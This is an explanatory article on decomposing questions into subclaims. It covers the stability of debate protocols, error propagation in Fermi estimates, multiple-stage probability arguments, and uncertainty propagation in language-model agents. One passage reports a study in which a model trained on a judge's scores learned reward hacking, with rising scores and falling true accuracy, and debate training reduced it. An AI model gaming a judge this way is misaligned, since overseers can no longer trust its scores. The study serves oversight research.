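The definition of stability in the paper's 2025 version left out errors that occur together. It considered only estimates that stay within ε of the truth regardless of the answers to earlier subclaims, and required the conclusion to move by less than ε.

Suppose a conclusion is decided by majority vote among 99 subclaims, all true. If Bob gives each an independent 10% chance of being false, the majority almost never changes. But if he instead gives a 19.8% chance that 50 of them, chosen at random, are false together, each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, and his probability for the conclusion is almost 20 percentage points off. The corrected version, from July 2026, accounts for such linked errors. It allows errors to grow on the way up the tree but limits how fast they grow.

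Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally proposed voting to make fragile arguments stable, provided each claim has enough independent evidence. But voting doesn't help against linked errors. If three votes all agree, Bob can doubt each by 10 points and the result by 15, so voting raises ρ instead of lowering it.

### True conclusions that lose

The protocol still rejects some conclusions that both debaters know to be true. This happens when every split that Alice can answer efficiently is unstable. The clearest case is a long proof in which each claim needs all q of the claims below it. Then ρ equals q, and the number of debates needed grows like the number of leaves, so debate saves no work over checking the whole tree.

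Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. The proof checker would also catch the kind of errors exposed when AI agents formalised published proofs. The proposal doesn't cover fragile arguments that can't be formalised, such as a legal case in which every step has to hold.

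A newer protocol shows more clearly when a flaw can be located. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can then either pick one to examine or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to them, in which case Alice loses. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those must be wrongly listed, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her with one random pick. If she lists 50 of 99 papers, one wrongly listed paper could change the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

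If ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels, a single debate about a false claim has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching Alice. A full three-level tree with 99 subclaims per split has 970,299 leaves.

The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Honesty is also each side's best policy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns only verdicts. They point out that all earlier theory of debate did this. To accept more fragile arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge. The theory would still assume that the verdicts at the leaves are right.

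### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models judging the leaves. Neither side clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about one half.

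Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the rules reward and what models can learn through training, and don't regard it as a refutation of the theory. Small models that can't split a question coherently don't meet the theory's conditions. The experiment also used shallow trees without planted flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol works despite errors that nobody can locate.

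Ordinary debate has given better results on a related problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a single model on mathematics tasks, using a judge model's scores as the reward. The scores kept rising, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this effect. This is evidence that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool, but an opponent that can find the mistakes in a mathematics solution might still be unable to find one wrong step among thousands.

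## When errors cancel in numerical estimates

A yes-or-no subanswer is either right or wrong, but a number can be wrong by any amount and in either direction. Suppose one helper puts the family's fuel saving at €8,000, which is €500 too high, and another puts the saving on tax, insurance and repairs at €2,500, which is €500 too low. The two errors cancel when the savings are added, so the total of €10,500 is still correct.

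### Sums and differences

If n items have independent errors with the same spread s (the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the truth), their total has a spread of s × √n. This grows more slowly than the total, because items that are too high partly offset those that are too low. Twelve bills of about €100, each uncertain by €20, add up to €1,200, give or take €69. Each bill is uncertain by 20% but the total by only 6%. If one bill is far larger than the rest, however, the errors in the others are too small to offset its error.

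Subtraction tends to leave a larger error relative to the result than addition does. The family compares savings of €10,500 with a price of €9,000, which leaves a margin of €1,500. If each of the three figures has an independent error with a spread of €500, the margin has a spread of €866, more than half its size. If the errors are also bell-shaped, the comparison would be wrong about 4% of the time.

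### Products

To estimate how many times drivers in a country use a fast charger each year, you could multiply the number of people by the number of cars per person, the share of cars that are electric, the number of long trips per car each year and the number of charging stops per trip. This is a *Fermi estimate*, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good estimates from very little data.

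In a product, the ratio between an estimate and the truth matters more than the difference. If one factor is twice its true value and another is half its true value, the errors cancel exactly. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. In base-10 logarithms, doubling a factor is an error of +0.30 and halving it is an error of −0.30.

Let the error of each factor have a spread of σ on this scale, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two factors. The variance of a sum (the square of its spread) is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every pair, counted in both orders. That makes n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², so the spread of the product is

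σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

Suppose a direct guess is uncertain by a factor of 10, and the alternative is to multiply five estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that about two thirds of such estimates fall between half and twice the truth. If the errors are independent, the product's spread on a log scale is √5, or 2.24, times that of one estimate. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 2^2.24, or 4.7, which is better than the direct guess. If the correlation ρ between each pair of errors is 0.5, the spread is √15, or 3.87, times that of one estimate, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 15, which is worse than the direct guess. The two methods are equally uncertain when ρ is about 0.3.

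| Factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 8 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 39 | 171 | 1,024 |

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that it is better still when errors tend to go in opposite directions. With five factors and a ρ of −0.25, the formula gives a spread of zero.

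### Bias

Correlated errors can still differ from person to person. One helper may be optimistic about every factor and another pessimistic, so averaging their answers helps. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, and in a product that bias grows with the number of factors. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Five such factors make it about 2.5 times the true value, and ten make it more than six times the true value.

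If every item in a sum is 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high, however many items there are. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review, describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors. Division can remove a shared bias entirely. If someone overestimates both the distance a car drives in a year and the distance it drives per charge by 20%, their estimate of the number of charges per year is still right.

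People share some biases when they estimate frequencies. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes kill, and found that they overestimated small frequencies and underestimated larger ones. If people misjudge other quantities the same way, a product of several small shares will tend to come out too high, while a small share multiplied by a large population may come out about right because the two errors offset each other.

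### Estimates by people

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave five estimation problems to 151 business students. Half answered directly. The others answered a series of subquestions, which two of the researchers and a colleague had written without knowing the true answers. To estimate how many rolls of Polaroid colour film were used in the United States in a year, these students estimated the population, family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the rolls used per owner, and the share of film that was colour.

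The researchers divided each estimate by the true value, or the true value by the estimate, whichever gave the larger number. An error factor of 5 therefore means the estimate was either five times the true value or one fifth of it. The table shows the median error factor for each group of students who took the test.

| Quantity | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
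| High-school dropouts in a year | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Rolls of Polaroid colour film | 21, 10, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103, 18, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831, 351 | 148, 185 |

Splitting was significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most with the quantities that students knew least about. It also prevented many of the worst misses. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones. But splitting can't supply missing knowledge. Students had little idea what share of pupils had entered the contest or how many cards each had written, and their split estimates were still off by a factor of more than 100.

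The right answer for the contest was 66.5 million postcards. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, a misprint in the original article made it 66.5 billion, and other writers repeated the number without questioning it. A rough decomposition would have exposed the mistake, because even a million pupils would have had to write 66,500 cards each.

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, asked people 16 similar questions and varied how much help they got. The group with the most help received all the subquestions and instructions for combining the answers. One group got the subquestions without the instructions, and another had to list the relevant factors themselves.

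MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed the data, comparing the most-helped group with people who answered directly. On six questions with very large answers that people disagreed about, splitting cut the typical error factor from 99 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, it raised the factor from 1.8 to 2.3. These are errors in the group average, where individual errors had already largely cancelled. The factor of 99 was therefore mostly a shared bias, probably because people guess too low when they have no feeling for large numbers. Splitting seems to have helped mainly by avoiding this bias, and much less by letting independent errors cancel.

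MacGregor and Armstrong had sorted these questions after the fact, so they also ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten problems. The table shows the average (geometric mean) error factor of individual estimates.

| Quantity | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
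| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

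Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities. Dividing the error factor without splitting by the error factor with it gives an average improvement of 4.7 times across the six. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a 20-fold improvement, but their figure is the median difference between the two factors. On the four smaller quantities, splitting about doubled the error, mostly because of the estimate for Argentine immigrants.

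Only five of the ten differences were individually significant. Four favoured splitting (the area, the accidents, the wheat and the coin), and one, the immigrants, went against it. The size of the number is also an imperfect guide to whether splitting helps, because it depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco is large in inches but modest in miles. How little people know about the quantity probably matters more.

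Estimates of the number of immigrants show how splitting a quantity into parts can go wrong. People disagreed as much about each part as about the number itself. If four parts are each as uncertain as the whole, their product has twice the spread on a logarithmic scale, even if their errors are independent. The researchers had expected people to know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the median answer was off by a factor of almost two.

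The participants mostly worked with splits that researchers had prepared. When Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students make their own splits, those students did worse on both problems than 11 others who received a ready-made split, though the difference could have been due to chance. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people could learn to make useful splits for checking a number, but that one false fact in a split could seriously bias the result.

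### Probabilities by scenario

A probability can also be split, for example by scenario. Suppose 30% of the family's trips fall on holiday weekends, when the charger on the way is free 20% of the time, and that it is free 90% of the time on other trips. The chance of finding it free is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 90% = 69%.

This is a weighted average, so errors in the two charger figures partly cancel. If each has an independent error with a spread of 10 percentage points, the result has a spread of 7.6 points. But if the 30% share of holiday trips has the same spread, the result's spread rises to 10.3 points, and a direct guess that is typically off by 10 points would be just as good. An error in that share has a large effect because the two scenarios are so different.

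In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a general expression for the random error of a probability estimated by decomposition, based on the properties of its parts, and compared it with the error of a direct judgement. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* then tested decomposition on business students with 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities built up from conditional ones were more accurate than direct judgements, and more consistent when the students answered the same questions again. Combining the parts reduced random error and made the probabilities less extreme.

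### Estimates by language models

Results from tests on language models are more mixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 Fermi questions to 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the models answered with two prompts. One asked for a best estimate with step-by-step reasoning, and the other told the model to break the quantity into factors and multiply them. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of 10. Errors above 5 count as 5.

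| Model | General prompt | Splitting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.10 | 2.04 |

The three weakest models improved, while the other three made gains small enough to be due to chance. But this is a poor test of splitting, because both prompts required the final answer before the reasoning and the models' separate thinking mode was off, so they had to give a number before writing down any factors.

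In another test, five models had to list the factors first, and a program multiplied them. The average error of their combined answers rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population, made the answers even worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that correct arithmetic doesn't help if the factors are badly chosen, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further from the truth than a single wrong guess. The students in the 1975 experiment had an advantage because somebody had chosen the factors for them.

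The models also shared a bias similar to the one in people. All 15 overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. A model with a typical degree of this bias would estimate a true value of ten billion at about 500 million. The bias explained only about a sixth of the variation in the models' average errors between questions, but most of the remaining errors were also shared. Averaging repeated estimates therefore has the same limit as voting. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by just 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74% if the answers had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth.

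Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing LLM World Models* that the median of many guesses was consistently more accurate than a single guess, for both people and models, on questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried averaging on 15 questions from that study, one model's error fell by 22%, but the typical model's fell by only 2%. The model that improved most was also the one whose answers varied most between attempts.

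Older commercial models gained little from detailed prompts. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) scored Fermi answers from 0 to 1, deducting a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error. More structured instructions raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.50 and the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 by about 0.02.

Splitting probably matters less as models improve. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports large accuracy gains on factual questions for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but little or no gain for the leading models. None of these studies compares split and direct Fermi estimates from the strongest current models, which reason at length before answering and may well split a question without being told to.

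### When to split an estimate

Splitting an estimate into factors helps if the factors are sufficiently easier to estimate than the whole. If a direct guess is uncertain by a factor of 10, an estimate from five independent factors is at least as good when each is uncertain by a factor of 2.8 or less. With ten independent factors the limit is 2.1, and with ten factors and a ρ of 0.5 it is 1.4. A few well-known factors are therefore better than many doubtful ones. Taking the factors from different sources also helps, because one person's optimism or one wrong fact then doesn't affect them all.

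MacGregor and Armstrong recommend testing in advance whether splitting an estimate will help. If people say they know little about a quantity, about 20 of them should guess it directly. If the highest quarter of the guesses averages a million or more, splitting is worth considering. MacGregor and Armstrong would then compare how widely people's answers vary for the whole, each part and the recombined result, and keep the direct estimate if it varies less. This test can't detect a bias that everyone shares, because people may agree closely on a wrong number.

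Estimators' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. For people who split the question into parts, the figures were 33% and 9%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found that the ranges language models give for Fermi answers also contain the truth less often than their stated confidence implies. Such overconfidence can change a decision. If five factors that seem uncertain by a factor of 2 are really uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of 12 instead of 4.7.

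Once an estimate is split, the most uncertain factor deserves the most work. Suppose four independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and a fifth by a factor of 10, which makes the product uncertain by a factor of 15. Looking up the exact value of one of the first four reduces this only to 13, while narrowing the fifth to a factor of 3 reduces it to 6. A little data may be enough to narrow the fifth that much. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found that the estimates of six leading models were worth about as much as five samples from the real data. The family could therefore learn more by asking a dozen owners of electric cars how often they stop to charge than by asking a model.

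The family can also combine the direct guess and the split estimate by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other by a factor of 4.7, and their errors are independent, the geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of about 4.

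## Carrying confidence from subanswers up to the root

The helper who misread the lease could have reported "the landlord forbids chargers, but I'm only 70% sure". If every helper attached a probability like this, the person at the root could try to work out how likely the final answer is to be right, but they would need more than the probabilities to do it.

### What the probabilities leave open

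Suppose home charging requires five things, and each is 90% likely. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, 5 × 10% = 50%, so the probability that all five hold is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two ever fail together. It is at most 90%, because all five can't be more likely to hold than any one of them, and it reaches 90% if they always hold or fail together. If they are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

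For n subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general bounds are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

If one true subclaim is enough, the bounds are

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one true) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

With ten required subclaims at 90%, the first pair of bounds is 0% and 90%, which tells the family almost nothing. To get an exact answer, each subclaim needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

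P(all true) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the helper found all five facts in a leaflet that is 90% likely to be up to date. Each fact is right 96% of the time if the leaflet is current and 36% of the time if it isn't, or 90% overall. Each fact that proves right makes the leaflet more likely to be current, so the chance that the next fact is right rises from 90% for the first to 93.6%, 95.1%, 95.7% and 95.9%. Multiplying these five probabilities gives a 73% chance that all five facts are right.

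The conclusion may also be true for another reason. If the family only wants cheap charging, and there is a 30% chance of charging at work when home charging is impossible, the probability is

0.73 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 81%.

The table compares common rules for calculating confidence in the claim that all five subclaims hold. The second set of subclaims has the same average confidence as the first.

| Rule | Five at 90% | Four at 95%, one at 70% |
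|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 50% | 50% |
| Product | 59% | 57% |
| Weakest link (the lowest probability) | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Full model of the leaflet | 73% | needs different figures |

The weakest-link rule gives the upper bound, so its estimate can be far too high. Ought's rule of accepting a claim only if every step passed is also a weakest-link rule. The average can even exceed the upper bound, as it does in the last column. A full model avoids both problems but needs more information. A complete description of five yes-or-no subclaims takes 31 numbers because the subclaims can depend on each other in many ways. The leaflet model needs only three because it assumes one common cause.

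### The multiple-stage dispute

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He put Trump's chance at 2%, which works out at about 52% per stage. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) to argue that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages usually underestimate the overall probability.

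He gave three reasons. The first is that people forget to assume the earlier stages went well. Jeff Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of Trump. A Trump who had already won months of primaries would have been a stronger candidate, just as a leaflet that has been right four times deserves more trust.

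The second is that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. Ten stages at 95% multiply to 60%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 90% gets 35%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, figures that might have sounded overconfident without the market. Anyone who refuses to use such high figures can make any event look almost impossible by adding stages.

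The third reason is that an event can often happen without passing through every listed stage. Yudkowsky advised against this style of reasoning altogether. The example he considered worst was Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had already made a new version that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

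Trump's nomination is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The best-known defence of listing stages came from a much longer argument, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report first released in 2021. The report split the claim that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, notes that Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the previous ones, so the calculation has the right form.

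Carlsmith acknowledged the danger of multiplying stages, but argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires. Listing premises also helps people find where they disagree. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, in both positive and negative forms. A critic assigned three condensed premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while Carlsmith's figures implied about 5%.

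The choice of what to list can raise or lower the result. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report lists what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, when it could have listed what must happen for the world to become safe. Suppose someone names six requirements and gives each 60%. The probability of catastrophe is about 5% if these are requirements for catastrophe, and about 95% if they are requirements for safety. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look likely. Six routes at 10% each add up to 60%, but the true figure is only 10% if the routes overlap completely.

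Multiplying the probabilities is correct if they are conditional, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate conditional probabilities well. Using them helped business students with general-knowledge questions, but judging the sixth stage of an unprecedented event is harder. An easy precaution is to list the requirements for both the event and its opposite. If the two resulting probabilities don't add up to about 100%, at least one list is wrong.

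### ProbTree

Language models can produce confidence scores as well as answers. An early method for passing these up a tree is ProbTree, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, built on GPT-3. It works in four steps:

1. The model splits the question into a tree. The average log probability of the words in a split serves as the score for that split.
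2. Starting at the leaves, the model answers each question from memory and again from retrieved documents. Above the leaves, it also produces a third answer from the subanswers.
3. Each answer comes with an explanation, and the average log probability of the explanation's words measures the model's confidence.
4. The node keeps the answer with the highest score and passes both upward.

For an answer based on n subanswers, the score also includes the scores from below:

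(split + subanswer 1 + … + subanswer n + own explanation) / (n + 2).

Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a geometric mean of probabilities. If every part scores 90%, the result is 90% however many subanswers there are, so the score doesn't estimate the chance that everything below is right. However, it only has to rank three candidate answers.

ProbTree chose fairly well among its three candidate answers. On three sets of multi-hop questions, it scored 3.9, 7.3 and 5.2 points higher than the best comparable method on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Adding Google results accounted for 1.5 of the 3.9 points on the first set. Picking one of the three answers at random lowered the score by 11 to 20 points. Taking the most common of 15 sampled answers lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, so ProbTree did not do much better than a vote, though it needed fewer calls to the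 model.

ProbTree could sometimes correct for a bad split at the root. One question asked which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in a hall of fame. The last subquestion asked for the drummer, so a method that used the last subanswer as its final answer returned "Neil Peart". ProbTree's root also used the original question and returned "Rush".

Cao and colleagues read 150 answers marked wrong and traced 85 of them to faulty scoring or annotations. Misplaced confidence caused 16 of the 65 real errors, about a quarter. In these cases, a node had the right answer available but selected another.

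### Inherited uncertainty in agents

Later methods mostly follow agents through a series of steps. SAUP, from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combines the uncertainty Uᵢ of each step with a weight Wᵢ:

U = √((W₁²U₁² + … + W_N²U_N²) / N).

Squaring makes one very doubtful step count for more than several slightly doubtful ones. The weight rises when the agent seems to be drifting from the question or when its action doesn't match what it then observes. A statistical model trained on labelled examples uses these signals to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off or far off.

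Zhao and colleagues measured how well SAUP's uncertainty scores separated right from wrong final answers. They used AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% over methods that assess a single step.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate a step's own uncertainty from what it inherits. Suppose an agent has to find the birth year of a film's director and can't decide between two candidates. Once it picks one, the year is easy to look up, so the second step appears certain although the final answer is a coin toss. In terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits,

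total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier choices + information the earlier choices carry about this one.

Here the first term is zero and the second is one bit. Computing the second term exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of choices. UProp instead samples ten runs, with ten alternative choices at each step, and treats widely varying alternatives as a sign that later steps inherit more uncertainty.

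UProp's average AUROC on operating-system tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method. On questions that need implicit reasoning, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593, so UProp was better but still not far from guessing. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 points. UProp estimates that inherited uncertainty makes up most of the total after the first few steps.

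*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these methods need repeated sampling, token probabilities or labelled runs, which makes them hard to use with many commercial models. A less demanding alternative is to keep the agent's stated confidence and its reasons in the record that later steps read. SAUP and UProp also follow a single line of steps, whereas a step that combines subanswers has several inputs. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) extends the idea to networks in which one agent can receive results from several others, because an agent may look confident while relying on contaminated input.

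A single score passed to the next node leaves out what else might be true. Suppose a helper reports a 70% chance that the landlord forbids chargers and a 30% chance that chargers are allowed. The person above then learns that a neighbour has a charger, which is five times as likely if chargers are allowed as if they are forbidden. The odds in favour of permission rise from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of about 68%, so the more likely answer is now that chargers are allowed.

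*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to make this kind of update. The system passes on several candidate answers, a weight for each and a compressed form of the model's internal activity, then revises the weights when new evidence arrives. In tests with two small models on four sets of questions, LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.59 for SAUP and 0.56 for UProp. About 83% of its answers were right, rising to 95% in the half it scored as safest.

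The comparison somewhat favours LProp because the tests centred on revising an inherited answer, which SAUP and UProp were not designed to do. LProp also needs access to a model's internal activity and must be trained separately for each model.

### How small overconfidence grows

Suppose helpers are right 95% of the time but report 97% confidence, their errors are independent, and every node must be right for the root to be right. The two-point gap is hard to notice at a single node, but it grows when confidences are multiplied across nodes.

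| Nodes | Stated chance that all are right | True chance | Stated divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 95% | 1.02 |
| 13 | 67% | 51% | 1.3 |
| 40 | 30% | 13% | 2.3 |
| 121 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 12 |

A conclusion this sensitive to small errors fails the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured the effect on chains of four unrelated questions. A model's confidence in single answers was off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average. When they multiplied the four confidences to predict whether the whole chain would be right, the average error grew to 36–53 points. In the one condition where they could compare causes, overconfidence mattered about ten times as much as dependence between the errors.

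Dependence between steps mattered more in long household tasks. After 20 steps, the product of the true success rates per step was 49%, but 62% of runs had made no mistake. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The product was too low because mistakes tended to cluster in the same runs. Overconfidence raises the estimate and clustered errors lower it, but the two effects don't reliably cancel.

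### Testing calibration at the root

Confidence is *calibrated* if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Calibrated nodes don't guarantee a calibrated root. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin toss decides two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is the right confidence for both. Multiplying these confidences gives 25% for the whole task, but the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

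Calibration therefore has to be tested on whole trees. A tester collects finished trees whose root questions have known answers, groups them by the confidence stated at the root, and compares that confidence with each group's success rate. The intermediate answers don't need checking. With 100 trees in a group and a success rate of 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of four percentage points, so a test of this size can detect large calibration errors but not small ones.

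Averages can hide those errors. Lin and colleagues had a model answer 300 multi-hop questions and estimate, at each step, the chance that its final answer would be right. The estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, though few runs got that far. A standard correction, fitted to all steps together, cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 points to 2.8 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. Anyone testing a decomposition tree should likewise report results separately for each depth.

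Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless. In the household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. The correction reduced its calibration error to almost zero by giving practically every run the same 11% chance of success. This matched the average success rate but didn't distinguish the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. Counting the steps so far gave an AUROC of 0.77, and any confidence method should have to beat a baseline this simple.

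Stronger models aren't always better calibrated. On the same 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than the older Qwen2.5-32B (72% compared with 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large.

### When a node should abstain

A node that isn't sure enough can leave its answer blank, ask for more information or hand the question to somebody else. The classic rule, due to the computer scientist C. K. Chow, compares costs. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining costs c, the node should abstain when

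(1 − p) × L > c,

where p is its calibrated confidence. Suppose a wrong answer about the lease would cost the family €2,000 and a lawyer can settle the matter for €100. The helper should then answer only when at least 95% sure, and at 70% should ask the lawyer.

Because of masking, a node in a tree should multiply L by s, the chance that its error changes the root answer:

(1 − p) × s × L > c.

If s is one third, the helper needs to be only 85% sure. If s is zero, as it is for the car's range when there is a working charger on the way, no check is worth paying for. Chow's rule also assumes that the help is always right. If the lawyer may be wrong too, the family should compare the expected loss from the helper's answer with the fee plus the expected loss from the lawyer's answer.

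The right kind of help depends on the source of the doubt. If it's unclear whether "Can the family charge at home?" refers to any socket or only a proper charging point, the helper should ask the family. If the helper doesn't know what the lease permits, rereading the lease might help, but asking the family probably won't.

A blank shouldn't automatically make the question above it blank. If each of the car tree's 13 nodes independently abstains 10% of the time, passing every blank upward would leave the root blank in about 75% of trees. Some blanks don't matter, such as one about the wiring when the landlord has already refused permission. When a blank does matter, the bounds show how much. If two required subclaims are each 90% likely and a third is unknown, the chance that all three hold is between 0% and 90%, and the person answering the question above should ask for the missing answer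 before committing to anything.

Timing matters most when an action is hard to undo. In the household tasks, the first mistake came on average a third of the way through a run for one model and a fifth for the other. Both models then gave their next action about an 85% chance of being right, so a rule that called for help below 80% confidence would have missed the typical first mistake. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than a tenth of the runs succeeded, because the agents had used up too many of their 50 steps. The family would do better to have someone check the lease before it sells the old car, however confident the helper sounds.
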